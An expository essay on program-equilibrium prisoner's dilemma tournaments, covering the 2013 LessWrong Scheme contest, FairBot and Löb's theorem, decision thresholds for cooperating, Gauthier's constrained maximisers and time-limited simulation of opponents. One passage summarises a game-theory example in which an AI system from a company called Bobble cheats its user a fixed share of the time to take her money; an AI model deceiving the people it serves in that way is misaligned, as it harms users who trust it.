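# Judging whether another program will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma tournament when it cannot be proved

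## The game, and why a program usually cannot prove what its opponent will do

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom chooses to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) analyses a version in which two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting therefore earns one point more whatever the other player does (3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, 1 instead of 0 against a defector). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the same feature in the story behind the name, in which a prisoner gains by confessing whether or not the other stays silent. If both players defect for this reason, they get 1 point each, when they could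 have had 2 each by cooperating.

In standard game theory, if the players meet only once and have no reputation at stake, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. This means it is the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other player's program as input and then picks an action. Submitting a program that always defects is risky, because the opposing program can read its code and respond to it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to the 1980s, when the economist Ken Binmore considered players as machines that exchange their code numbers before play, though he still held that cooperating was irrational. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the subject's central concept, the program equilibrium,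 which is a pair of submitted programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. In some program equilibria of the prisoner's dilemma, both programs cooperate.

An entrant in such a game usually wants to write a conditional cooperator, a program that cooperates if it judges that its opponent will cooperate and defects otherwise. The hard part is judging what the opponent will do. A proof that the opponent will cooperate would settle the question, and there is an elegant theory of programs that search for such proofs, but it has been of little use to people who had to submit a program.

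### The 2013 rules

In 2013 Alex Mennen organised a tournament of this kind on the discussion forum LessWrong. Each entrant submitted one function in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp. The function took the opponent's source code as its only input and had to return the symbol C or D. Every program met every other program once, and the highest total score won. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) lists 21 entries, so each played 20 matches.

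A program had ten seconds to answer in each match. It could use random numbers, clocks and parallel threads, but it could not read files or access the network. Entrants could describe their strategies in public, but they could not copy one another's code or contribute to more than one entry.

Mennen gave each program its opponent's source code but not its own. A program that needed its own source, for instance to compare it with the opponent's or pass it to a simulated opponent, had to reconstruct it by quining, a standard trick for writing code that reproduces its own text.

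The payoffs were the 3, 2, 1 and 0 given above. Any result except C or D, such as a timeout, a crash or meaningless output, counted as "Other". A program with the result "Other" scored as if it had cooperated, but its opponent scored as if that program had defected. The full table follows, with the row program's points first.

| | C | D | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
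| **Other** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Mennen chose this scoring so that nobody would have a reason to submit a program that hangs, or to trick an opponent into hanging. Failing to answer always scores worse than defecting, as the bottom two rows show, and a program gets no more points when its opponent hangs than when its opponent defects. One participant objected that there is still a slight reason to make an opponent hang. A defector gets 1 point either way, but its opponent gets 0 for hanging and 1 for defecting, and a rival's lost point helps in a contest for first place.

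Investigating an opponent takes time, and a program that runs out of time against a defector gets 0, the same score as if it had cooperated without investigating. If two programs investigate each other until both run out of time, each gets 0, which is less than if both had simply defected.

### Five basic programs

CooperateBot, DefectBot and RandomBot all ignore their opponent. CooperateBot always cooperates, DefectBot always defects, and RandomBot chooses at random, with even odds unless its author has weighted them. Against an even-odds RandomBot, DefectBot gets 3 points half the time and 1 point the other half, an average of 2, while RandomBot averages half a point. Cooperating with RandomBot gains nothing, because its choice doesn't depend on its opponent.

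CliqueBot cooperates only with an exact copy of its own source code. Barasz and colleagues credit versions of the idea to Howard and to McAfee in the 1980s, as well as to Tennenholtz. Two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium because each gets 2 points, and a player who switches to any other program meets a defection and gets at most 1. No program can defect against CliqueBot while it cooperates, because it cooperates only with copies of itself, which cooperate back.

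Its weakness is that the match has to be exact. Critch points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the two copies defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. Filan discussed the same problem in *49*, a February 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP, with Caspar Oesterheld, who studies program games at Carnegie Mellon University. Oesterheld's examples were a stray space and two people who write the same rule in opposite order, one beginning with "if equal, cooperate" and the other with "if different, defect". People who write independently will almost never produce the same text unless they can agree on one beforehand, and the 2013 ban on shared code ruled out the obvious way to do that.

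Unlike CliqueBot, which compares the text of its opponent's code with its own, FairBot searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. If the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A known fault is that it cooperates with CooperateBot and earns 2 points, when defecting would have earned it 3.

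### Why two FairBots cooperate

Two FairBots, each of which cooperates if it proves that the other will, cooperate with each other. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev. Neither program has an instruction to go first, so both searches seem bound to run until they give up, leaving both programs to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them, as well as Critch, got it wrong at first. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that about 95% of a group of about a hundred computer science students and faculty predicted defection, after being given five minutes to discuss the question in groups.

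The proof rests on Löb's theorem, which applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Such a system is strong enough to express statements about what programs do. If □A means "there is a proof of A in this system", then □A → A means that A is true if it has a proof. Löb's theorem is that the system can prove □A → A only if it can prove A itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove □A → A for every statement A.

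Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. Barasz and colleagues argue as follows.

1. The code of the two programs shows that □A → B and □B → A. If a proof exists that one cooperates, the other will find it and cooperate.
2. So if both statements have proofs, both are true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each half: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
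4. Putting these together gives □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. This has the form that Löb's theorem requires, so the system proves "A and B". Each FairBot finds its proof, and both cooperate.

Many people find this correct but unsatisfying. Critch and colleagues give a version in words that comes closer to a mechanism. It uses a sentence Ψ, "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate." If the programs could verify Ψ, they could also verify that they will cooperate, and verifying that makes them cooperate. So Ψ is true. This reasoning is itself a proof of Ψ, so the programs can verify Ψ and therefore cooperate.

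Critch and colleagues also study a program called CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". Although it cooperates by default, two CUPODs that can search through long enough proofs defect against each other, by the same theorem with cooperation and defection swapped. In both cases, both programs take the action they were searching for a proof of.

A FairBot that searches every possible proof never finishes when there is none to find, so a real one needs a limit. Critch's version, called DUPOC in the later paper for "defect unless proof of cooperation", accepts only proofs of at most k characters. Ordinary Löb's theorem does not cover this case, because a proof may exist but be too long, so Critch proved a bounded form. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and write □ₙ for "there is a proof of at most n characters". Suppose the system proves, for all k, that □ₙp(k) → p(k), where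 n depends on k and grows sufficiently faster than the logarithm of k. Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. When n equals k and p(k) is "FairBot cooperates with its copy at limit k", this means that two limited FairBots cooperate once the limit is large enough. If the limit is too small for any proof to fit, both defect.

Two FairBots can cooperate despite differences that would make CliqueBot defect. They can be written in different programming languages, have different length limits and, under certain conditions, even search in different formal systems. If proofs took little compute and all opponents were like this, proof search would be nearly all a program needed to judge its opponent.

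### Why a proof is usually out of reach

Part of the difficulty is theoretical. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this result to every question about a program's behaviour whose answer is not the same for all programs, including whether it will cooperate with a given opponent. A commenter under Mennen's results concluded that analysing an opponent's source code is not guaranteed to reveal anything interesting unless the opponent's author wrote it to be analysed.

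Another commenter replied that the theorem rules out less than this suggests. No program can cooperate with everything that always cooperates and defect against everything else, but a program can cooperate with everything that always cooperates and defect against everything that always defects. Such a program is easy to write. The sample entry in the tournament's announcement already did this by running the opponent once against a one-line CooperateBot and cooperating if the opponent cooperated. Given enough time, it answers correctly for both groups, however convoluted their code. It has no guarantee for programs that sometimes cooperate and sometimes defect, which include every conditional cooperator.

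Because of the ten-second limit in the 2013 rules, every match ends, so anyone could in principle find out what an opponent will do by running the match. The halting problem in its original form does not apply, but a similar argument does. An entry might have a routine that takes any opponent's code and predicts, within four seconds, whether that opponent will cooperate with the entry. The opponent also has the entry's code, so it can run the same routine on itself, wait for the prediction and do the opposite. Therefore no routine that fits comfortably inside the time limit can be right about every opponent. The impossibility results do not establish how often such a routine would be wrong about the twenty opponents it actually meets.

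In practice, the search takes too long well before any of this matters. Critch and colleagues specify, for simplicity, a program that goes through all strings of text in alphabetical order and checks whether each is a valid proof. The time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. One participant in 2013 estimated that a program could run about ten billion instructions in ten seconds. An alphabet of 64 symbols gives almost 69 billion strings of six characters, so even at one instruction per string the search could not check them all in that time, and no useful fact about a Scheme program has a proof that short. *AI cooperation in practice*, a LessWrong post that sets two proof-searching programs against each other, gives them a limit of 3^^^^3, which is fine for a puzzle even though no physical computer could count that high.

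Alphabetical search is deliberately crude, and Critch and colleagues are right that the theorem does not depend on the search order. If the programs try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. Proof assistants, the software in which mathematicians and engineers write machine-checked proofs, use heuristics that do far better than alphabetical order. In 2022 Critch and colleagues posed the open problem of making two such FairBots cooperate on an ordinary retail computer, and conjectured that it could be done. They also asked how much the two programs could differ and still cooperate, which is the question that matters for a tournament among strangers, because a proof prepared in advance helps against code the programmer has foreseen, but the search has to start afresh against unfamiliar code.

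The 2013 entrants were in the worst position, because a FairBot would have had to fit a theorem prover inside a single Scheme function and use it to prove things about the opponent's code, which might contain a different theorem prover trying to prove things about the FairBot. One participant called this a poor strategy for the tournament. Another, who knew the theory well, expected a proof-searching entry to run out of time before finding the kind of proof that Löb's theorem guarantees.

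Whether a program can prove that its opponent will cooperate also depends on how the opponent was written. Critch and colleagues note that a FairBot rewards only cooperation it can verify, so an opponent made of "spaghetti code" gets no cooperation in return for its own. An author can make verification easier by writing a modal agent, which Barasz and colleagues define as a program whose choices depend only on which statements about its opponent have proofs. For any two modal agents, an algorithm can work out the result without searching through proofs. An author could also attach a proof to the program, so that the opponent only has to check it, which is much easier than finding one. A commenter on the 2013 results proposed a rule that the organiser's software would check each program's proofs about itself. But the actual rules did not require entrants to write code that others could follow,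 and entrants who hoped to exploit an opponent had a reason not to.

Even short, clear programs can be hard to analyze. Critch and colleagues could not prove what happens when a FairBot meets a CUPOD, although each is only a few lines long apart from the proof checker. They conjectured that the FairBot defects and the CUPOD cooperates.

### What a failed search means

A FairBot defects when it finds no proof that its opponent will cooperate, but the lack of a proof does not show that the opponent will defect. If a FairBot's limit is too small to fit even the short proof that CooperateBot cooperates, it defects against CooperateBot, which always cooperates. This is a false negative, because the FairBot fails to recognise a cooperative opponent.

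A program that cooperates by default can make the opposite error. Critch and colleagues consider a CUPOD limited to proofs of ten characters that meets DefectBot, which always defects. A hard-working undergraduate could write out a proof that DefectBot will defect, but the proof is longer than ten characters, so the CUPOD doesn't find it, cooperates and gets 0. Against the same DefectBot, a CUPOD with a limit of a billion characters finds the proof and defects.

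Removing the limit does not always help either. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove that FairBot will defect. It would have to prove that it contains no proof of the false statement that DefectBot cooperates. That amounts to proving its own consistency, which Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Barasz and colleagues therefore used a stronger system in PrudentBot, an improved FairBot that also requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot looks for this second proof in Peano arithmetic with its consistency added as an axiom. Without the stronger system, PrudentBot could not cooperate with a copy of itself. Barasz and colleagues also note that one can write programs whose choice cannot be settled by any system in their series of ever stronger ones.

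If FairBot's search finds no proof, the opponent may defect, it may cooperate but with a proof too long to find in time, or its choice may have no proof either way. FairBot defects in all three cases. This keeps it safe, but it plays exactly like DefectBot against opponents it cannot analyse in time, and it gets 1 point from conditional cooperators that would have given it 2. If it doesn't stop searching before the time limit, it does even worse and gets 0 points from every opponent that defects.

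Instead of proving what its opponent will do, a program can try running it. Scheme makes this easy because one built-in function turns source code into a running program. But if the opponent also begins by running the first program, each simulation contains another simulation, and none of them returns an answer before the ten seconds are up.

A participant in the 2013 discussion saw both difficulties before the tournament began. They asked whether a FairBot could finish within the limit, and suspected that people who agreed in advance on one CliqueBot would win. In the same comment, they asked more generally whether there are simple ways to get evidence that another program is likely to cooperate when no proof is available and simulating the program would also time out.

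## How much evidence makes cooperating the better choice

To decide whether to cooperate, a program needs to know how much its opponent's choice depends on its own. Evidence that the opponent will probably cooperate is not enough. CooperateBot always cooperates, whatever its opponent does, so the best reply is to defect, which earns 3 points instead of 2.

### The decision rule

Let p be the chance that the opponent cooperates given that this program cooperates, and let q be the chance that it cooperates given that this program defects. Under the 2013 payoffs, a cooperator gets 2 points if the opponent cooperates and nothing otherwise, so cooperating earns 2p on average. A defector gets 3 points if the opponent cooperates and 1 point otherwise, so defecting earns 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q on average. Cooperating is better when 2p > 1 + 2q, or p − q > 1/2.

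A time-out by the opponent counts here as a defection.

For any program that ignores its opponent, p and q are equal. Both are 1 for CooperateBot, 0 for DefectBot and 1/2 for a RandomBot that cooperates half the time. Defecting is the better choice against all three, and also against opponents that respond only a little. If an opponent cooperates 95% of the time with cooperators and 60% of the time with defectors, cooperating with it earns 1.9 points and defecting earns 2.2. Cooperating is better against an opponent that cooperates 60% of the time with cooperators and 5% of the time with defectors, because it earns 1.2 points while defecting earns 1.1, even though this opponent is much less likely to cooperate than the first.

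For other payoffs, let a be the score for defecting alone, b the score when both cooperate, c the score when both defect and d the score for cooperating alone. Cooperating is better when

p(b − d) − q(a − c) > c − d.

If the opponent's cooperation is worth the same to a cooperator as to a defector, so that b − d equals a − c, this reduces to p − q > (c − d)/(b − d). The 2013 payoffs have this property, but the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, which are common in work on the repeated game, do not. For those payoffs, the condition is 3p − 4q > 1, and the required gap between p and q depends on their values. The gap must exceed 1/3 if q is 0, and 1/2 if p is 1.

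The formula agrees with a published result. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, for which the threshold is 1/3. One program he studies is the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. A program that cooperates with it always gets cooperation back, and one that defects gets cooperation with probability ε, so the gap is 1 − ε. This is at least 1/3 when ε is at most 2/3, which is the limit Oesterheld gives for two such programs to be in equilibrium. Under the 2013 payoffs the limit drops to 1/2, the figure a participant gave when proposing the program for that tournament.

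### A field of a hundred opponents

Suppose that a program will meet 40 conditional cooperators, 20 CooperateBots and 40 DefectBots, and that the conditional cooperators judge it perfectly, so they cooperate exactly when it does. If it can't tell its opponents apart, p is 60% (everyone except the DefectBots) and q is 20% (the CooperateBots alone). The gap of 40 percentage points is too small to make cooperating the better choice. Defecting against everyone earns 1.40 points a match, compared with 1.20 for cooperating with everyone.

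If the program has a test that flags 90% of the conditional cooperators and 10% of each of the other groups, the test flags 36 conditional cooperators, 2 CooperateBots and 4 DefectBots. The gap among these 42 opponents is 36/42, or about 86%, so the program should cooperate with them. The gap among the other 58 is only 7%, so it should defect against them. The total points are as follows.

| Opponents | Always defect | Always cooperate | Cooperate if flagged |
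|---|---|---|---|
| 40 conditional cooperators | 40 | 80 | 76 |
| 20 CooperateBots | 60 | 40 | 58 |
| 40 DefectBots | 40 | 0 | 36 |
| **Average per match** | **1.40** | **1.20** | **1.70** |

A test that made no mistakes would earn 1.80, so this one captures three quarters of what there is to gain.

Under these payoffs, every mistake loses one point. A false negative scores 1 point instead of 2. A false positive scores 2 instead of 3 against a CooperateBot, and 0 instead of 1 against a DefectBot. The gain over always defecting is therefore the number of conditional cooperators flagged minus the number of other programs flagged, here 36 − 6 = 30 points over the hundred matches.

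This also means that a good test can be useless when few opponents are conditional cooperators. If only 5 of the 100 opponents were, the same test would flag 4.5 of them on average, along with 9.5 other programs, and the program using the test would do better to ignore the flag and defect. Cooperating with flagged programs breaks even when 10 of the 100 opponents are conditional cooperators. An entrant has to guess the make-up of the field before the tournament, and a bad guess can lower its score more than a mediocre test.

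The calculation so far assumes that conditional cooperators make no mistakes. In practice they face the same problem as this program, and some will fail to recognise that it would cooperate with them. If they recognise it 90% of the time, cooperating with flagged opponents earns 1.63 a match instead of 1.70. At 70% it earns 1.48, and at 50% it earns 1.34, which is less than always defecting. It breaks even with always defecting at a recognition rate a little above 58%.

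Even a program that could identify conditional cooperators with certainty should defect against them if they would recognise it as a cooperator less than half the time, because p would then be below 1/2. Opponents may also mistakenly cooperate with a program that defects, which weakens the case for cooperating. If they cooperate with 80% of cooperators and 30% of defectors, the gap is exactly 50 percentage points and cooperating has no advantage over defecting. An entrant therefore needs to write a program that judges opponents well and that opponents can judge well.

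### What "if this program cooperates" means

The program will do only one thing in a given match, so either p or q describes a case that doesn't happen. People disagree about how to interpret that case, which matters because on one reading p always equals q.

On that reading, the choice happens when the program runs, after both source codes are fixed. Unless the opponent uses random numbers or a clock, the two texts already determine its move, and nothing this program does in its ten seconds can change it. Defecting therefore scores higher whether the opponent cooperates or defects, just as confessing is better in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's story whatever the other prisoner does.

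On the other reading, the entrant makes the choice when submitting the program. An opponent that reads or runs the program may respond differently to one that cooperates in this match than to one that defects. Then p and q compare two possible submissions and can differ by as much as 1. The definition of program equilibrium uses this comparison.

A related dispute surrounds Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it predicted that the player would leave behind a second, open box containing a small sum. Some people take both boxes because the contents are already fixed. A participant in the 2013 discussion asked a few of them to imagine writing a program to make the choice, with the predictor reading the program before filling the boxes. They said they would write one that takes only the closed box. Another participant replied that people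 who reason about causes should be expected to say this, because the program's text comes before the prediction and affects it. This was only a handful of conversations, but the same reasoning applies to a tournament, where an entrant writes the code before any opponent reads it. Both camps can therefore agree that the entrant should choose by comparing possible submissions. They still disagree about what a program should do if it could choose afresh during a match, which a submitted program cannot do.

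A program that applies the rule while running still needs a workable definition of "if", and one candidate comes from formal logic. Critch and colleagues proposed a program called CIMCIC, short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent". As Oesterheld describes it, CIMCIC looks for a proof of the statement "if CIMCIC cooperates with this opponent, the opponent cooperates with CIMCIC", and cooperates if it finds one.

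CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its cooperation implies its opponent's. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so if the system could prove that CIMCIC defects, it could also prove that CIMCIC's cooperation implies anything at all. CIMCIC would then find that proof and cooperate, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore never proves that CIMCIC defects. CIMCIC's weakness is that the statement it proves covers only what happens if it cooperates. Against CooperateBot, that statement is trivially true, so CIMCIC cooperates and gives up the point it would gain by defecting.

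PrudentBot's extra condition, a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, checks something close to q. To handle opponents that use random numbers, Oesterheld loosens this condition to a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is too high, PrudentBot defects against good partners. For example, an ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1 defects against DefectBot 90% of the time, so a PrudentBot with θ = 0.95 defects against it, although the gap is 0.9 and cooperating is clearly better. The DefectBot check is also somewhat imprecise, since an opponent may treat a one-line program that always defects differently from a long program that happens to defect in this match.

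Another approach is to find where the opponent's code runs this program, substitute C and then D for the result, and compare what the opponent does. This defines what would happen "if" this program cooperated or defected, without any proof search. In 2013 a participant who posted as Sniffnoy was working on a program like this. It would go through the opponent's code branch by branch and add up the chance that its own choice could affect the outcome. Suppose the opponent cooperates outright 1% of the time and otherwise runs this program and copies it. This program's choice matters only when it is copied, so the chance of having an effect is 99%. The program would cooperate if the total was at least 1/2, a threshold that Sniffnoy took from the tournament's payoffs. It would defect against CooperateBot, DefectBot and RandomBot, and cooperate with opponents like the one in the example if their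 chance of cooperating outright was at most 1/2.

Sniffnoy later decided that this was the wrong quantity, and that the program should instead estimate p − q, the amount its choice changes the opponent's probability of cooperating. For example, an opponent might toss a coin, copy this program on heads and do the opposite on tails. This program's choice affects the outcome every time, so the original plan would cooperate. But the opponent cooperates half the time in either case, so p − q is zero and defecting earns one point more. The revised plan still misses some kinds of dependence, because putting C or D into the opponent's code works only where the opponent runs this program. It finds no dependence in a CliqueBot, which never runs its opponent.

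The rule also treats each match separately, but an opponent may decide by looking at how this program treats others, for instance by running it against CooperateBot. In the field of a hundred, exploiting all 20 CooperateBots gains 20 points. If this causes conditional cooperators to defect, the program loses a point for each one it then defects against, so it comes out behind if it loses the cooperation of more than 20 of the 40 conditional cooperators. An entrant wants to compare the total scores of whole programs, and p − q gives the right answer only if changing the response to one opponent doesn't affect what the others do.

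### Gauthier's condition for people

The philosopher David Gauthier made a similar calculation about people in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), a book that tries to derive moral constraints from self-interest. He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever benefits it most at the moment, which in a prisoner's dilemma means defecting. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone it believes is also a constrained maximiser and defects against everyone else. Gauthier called people translucent if others can judge their disposition more accurately than by guessing, but not with certainty.

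Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let m be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and f the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for one of its own kind and gets exploited. In every other case both people defect. With the 2013 payoffs, a constrained maximiser averages 1 + rm − (1 − r)f points. It gains a point from each successful meeting with its own kind and loses a point each time it is fooled. A straightforward maximiser averages 1 + 2rf, because it gets 3 points instead of 1 whenever it fools someone. Constraint pays better when

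m/f > 1 + 1/r.

If half the population is constrained, recognition must be more than three times as common as being fooled for constraint to do better. With m at 2/3 and f at 1/5, constrained maximisers average slightly more than straightforward ones, 1.23 points to 1.20. If only a tenth of the population is constrained, the ratio must exceed 11. Even when nearly everyone is constrained, it must exceed 2, because a defector who passes for a cooperator gains 2 extra points. The earlier rule includes this same gain from defecting through q.

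The formula assumes that two constrained maximisers either both recognise each other or both defect. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined the argument to allow for accidental exploitation. If one constrained maximiser cooperates and the other mistakenly defects, the tournament's payoffs give them 0 and 3, an average of 1.5. Mutual defection would have given them 1 each, so the mistake hurts the one that cooperated but raises the pair's average.

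Franssen still found the argument defective because it can be taken to hold only for one person entering a population of simple rule-followers who are not rational actors. This is a serious problem for a theory of what all rational people would do, but a smaller one for an entrant who wants to score a candidate program against an assumed field, because every opponent is a fixed set of rules once submissions close. The objection applies again when the entrant tries to predict the field, which depends on what other people submit after making similar calculations.

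Critics have more often attacked a different step. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh separates the claim that it is rational to acquire the disposition from the claim that it is rational to act on it once acquired. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) reports that the most sceptically received part of Gauthier's programme is the idea that rational people would choose a disposition that binds their later choices, and adds that Gauthier never specified how they would do it. Both points have force against people, who can change their minds when the time comes to act. In a program game, the submitted code is binding because the organiser runs it as written. According to Uzan-Milofsky's *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (2006), Gauthier stopped defending the book in 1993 and came to think that the prisoner's dilemma had been the wrong starting point. He turned instead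 to the assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as it can trust the other to do the same.

### The price of evidence

All of this assumes that gathering evidence doesn't reduce a program's payoff. Work on program equilibrium usually assumes the same. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) notes an exception, a 2009 model by Lance Fortnow that uses time discounting. A small deduction for gathering evidence changes the theory considerably.

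Suppose modal agents such as FairBot and PrudentBot lose a small number of points, k, for each level of reasoning about proofs. CooperateBot and DefectBot lose nothing, FairBot loses k, and PrudentBot loses 2k because one of its proofs has to reason about provability itself. Two FairBots are then no longer in equilibrium, because a player facing FairBot does better with CooperateBot, which gets the same 2 points without the deduction. The best reply to CooperateBot is DefectBot, and the best reply to DefectBot is another DefectBot. If each player must choose one of these four programs without randomizing, the only equilibrium is for both to choose DefectBot.

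There is a better equilibrium if players choose their programs at random in the right proportions. Suppose nobody submits DefectBot. CooperateBot leaves it to others to punish defectors, so it avoids losing k, and it gets 2 points from everyone except PrudentBot, which exploits it. FairBot gets 2 − k from everyone. These averages are equal when PrudentBots make up a share k/2 of the field. PrudentBot loses a second k but gains an extra point from each CooperateBot, so it breaks even with FairBot when CooperateBots make up a share k. The rest are FairBots. With k = 0.1, the mixture is 10% CooperateBots, 5% PrudentBots and 85% FairBots, and everyone averages 1.9 points, the same as two FairBots get against each other. For small k, no other modal agent does better against this mixture.

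In simulations where successful programs multiply, a small disturbance sends the population slowly spiralling away from this equilibrium, whereas a population made up entirely of DefectBots is stable. But with a small k and almost any starting mixture of all four programs, the population goes round in a large cycle instead of collapsing into defection, and spends most of its time as nearly all FairBots. CooperateBots become slightly more common, PrudentBots multiply by exploiting them, and FairBots then replace the PrudentBots. This encouraging result depends on an artificial penalty. Because the penalty is set by the level of proof, FairBot loses as much for analysing a one-line CooperateBot as for analysing another theorem prover, when in reality the CooperateBot would take far less computation.

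Kovařík and colleagues study games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. In their main example, Alice can leave $100,000 in the bank or trust it to an AI system from a company called Bobble. If the system is honest, Alice and Bobble make $25,000 each. If it isn't, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Without further information, Alice stays away because Bobble would cheat. If Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the system and learn exactly what it will do, there is a new equilibrium in which Bobble cheats 7% of the time, and Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6. Compared with Alice staying away, this leaves her better off by $16,250 on average and Bobble by $25,000. The old equilibrium, in which Bobble probably cheats and Alice walks away without simulating, remains possible.

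Bobble cheats 7% of the time because, at that rate, a simulation saves Alice an average of $7,000 (7% of $100,000), which is exactly what it costs. If it were worth more, Alice would always simulate and Bobble would have no reason to cheat; if it were worth less, Alice would never simulate and Bobble would always cheat. Over a wide range of prices, a cheaper simulation would reduce Bobble's cheating but leave Alice's 5/6 unchanged, because that figure depends on Bobble's payoffs. At a price of $1,000, Bobble would cheat 1% of the time. So cheaper evidence doesn't necessarily lead anyone to gather more of it, and it can also do harm. In another of their examples, two partners would happily start a business together, but if one could cheaply simulate the other's choice of password and steal the profits, the other would refuse to join.

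They define the value of a simulation as how much better the simulator can do when it knows the other player's action than when it knows only the odds. In a plain prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to either action is to defect, so learning the action has no value, even if the simulation is accurate and takes little compute. Alice's simulation is valuable because her best reply changes with what she learns. A tournament program gains nothing from running the opponent once and seeing C if the opponent would have returned C anyway. The run is worth the compute only if it helps show how the opponent's action depends on the program's own.

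Under the 2013 rules, a program could investigate its opponent for almost ten seconds without penalty, but if it hadn't answered by the time limit, it was scored as if it had cooperated. In the field of a hundred, suppose that the test sometimes times out, equally often against every kind of opponent, and that conditional cooperators defect against a program that hangs. A timed-out match then earns 0.40 points on average, all from CooperateBots. The test still beats always defecting if it times out in fewer than about 23% of matches. If the program can instead stop the test just before the limit and defect, those matches earn 1.40 points on average, and the program never does worse than it would without the test.

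## Running the opponent under a time limit

A mirror program runs its opponent to see how it would play against the mirror program, then copies that move. Under the 2013 rules, it would rebuild its own source code by quining, pass that code to the opponent as input, run the opponent and return the result. It defects against DefectBot, which returns D almost at once, and, like FairBot, cooperates with CooperateBot, which returns C. Because a working mirror program does whatever the other player does, the gap p − q is 1, the maximum.

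If the opponent always gives the same answer to the same input, a run that finishes can be as informative as a proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) treats a successful simulation as a proof by computation of what the simulated program does.

### Two mirror programs

When mirror program A meets mirror program B, A runs B on A's source code. Before B can answer, it has to run A on B's source code, and that copy of A has to run B again, so no copy ever returns an answer. Under the 2013 rules, both programs time out and get 0 points each.

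Much of the theory sets aside programs that don't halt. Duclaux and colleagues focus on programs that search for proofs because of the risk of infinite recursion, and assume that every program they consider gives an answer against every other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, leave the outcome undefined if the programs don't halt. When they widen the class of programs, they add restrictions so that no player can use not halting as a strategy. Tournament entrants can't assume that their opponents will halt, so a program that runs its opponent needs a way to stop the run.

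A program that runs its opponent under a time limit must be able to interrupt the run. One participant in 2013 posted a draft that ran the opponent repeatedly until 9.5 seconds had passed, then gave the more common answer. The draft checked the clock only between runs, so against a copy of itself it would have got stuck in the first run. In Scheme, a program can avoid this by running the opponent in one thread and stopping it from another. Several 2013 entries did this and defected if the opponent took too long.

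### Dividing the time

Suppose each mirror program gives its opponent half of the time it has left. The first run gets 5 seconds, the run inside it gets 2.5 seconds, and so on. The thirteenth gets 1.2 milliseconds, and a fourteenth would get 0.6. If a run of less than a millisecond is too short to be useful, the program in the thirteenth run doesn't run its opponent and instead returns the default answer its author chose for this situation. The program one level up copies that answer, and so on up to the top. The whole match takes only a fraction of the ten seconds, because each program starts the next run almost immediately.

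If both programs default to the same move, they both play it. If A defaults to cooperation and B to defection, the outcome depends on how many nested runs fit in the time limit. With thirteen, the chain that starts with A ends with B, so A returns B's default and defects. The chain that starts with B ends with A, so B cooperates. A gets 3 points and B gets nothing. If a slightly faster machine has time for a fourteenth run, each program returns its own default and the scores are reversed.

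Halving is hard to arrange under the 2013 rules, because a simulated program received only its opponent's source code and had no direct way to detect that it had 2.5 seconds instead of ten. One participant pointed out that a program could interpret its opponent's code itself instead of using Scheme's built-in evaluator, and give it a false clock on which ten seconds pass in a tenth of a second. Another replied that two such programs would end up interpreting each other's interpreters until both ran out of time. If each layer of interpretation made the code a hundred times slower, the program five layers down would run one instruction in the time the top program ran ten billion.

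The simpler choice is a fixed limit. Suppose A always gives its opponent five seconds and B always gives its opponent nine. When A plays, its own timer goes off before the timers nested inside it, and A returns its default. When B plays, the first timer to go off belongs to the copy of A that B is running. That copy returns A's default, and B copies it. Both programs therefore play the default of the one with the shorter limit. If the limits are equal, each program's own timer goes off first and it returns its own default, so a mirror program that defaults to defection scores 3 points against one that defaults to cooperation.

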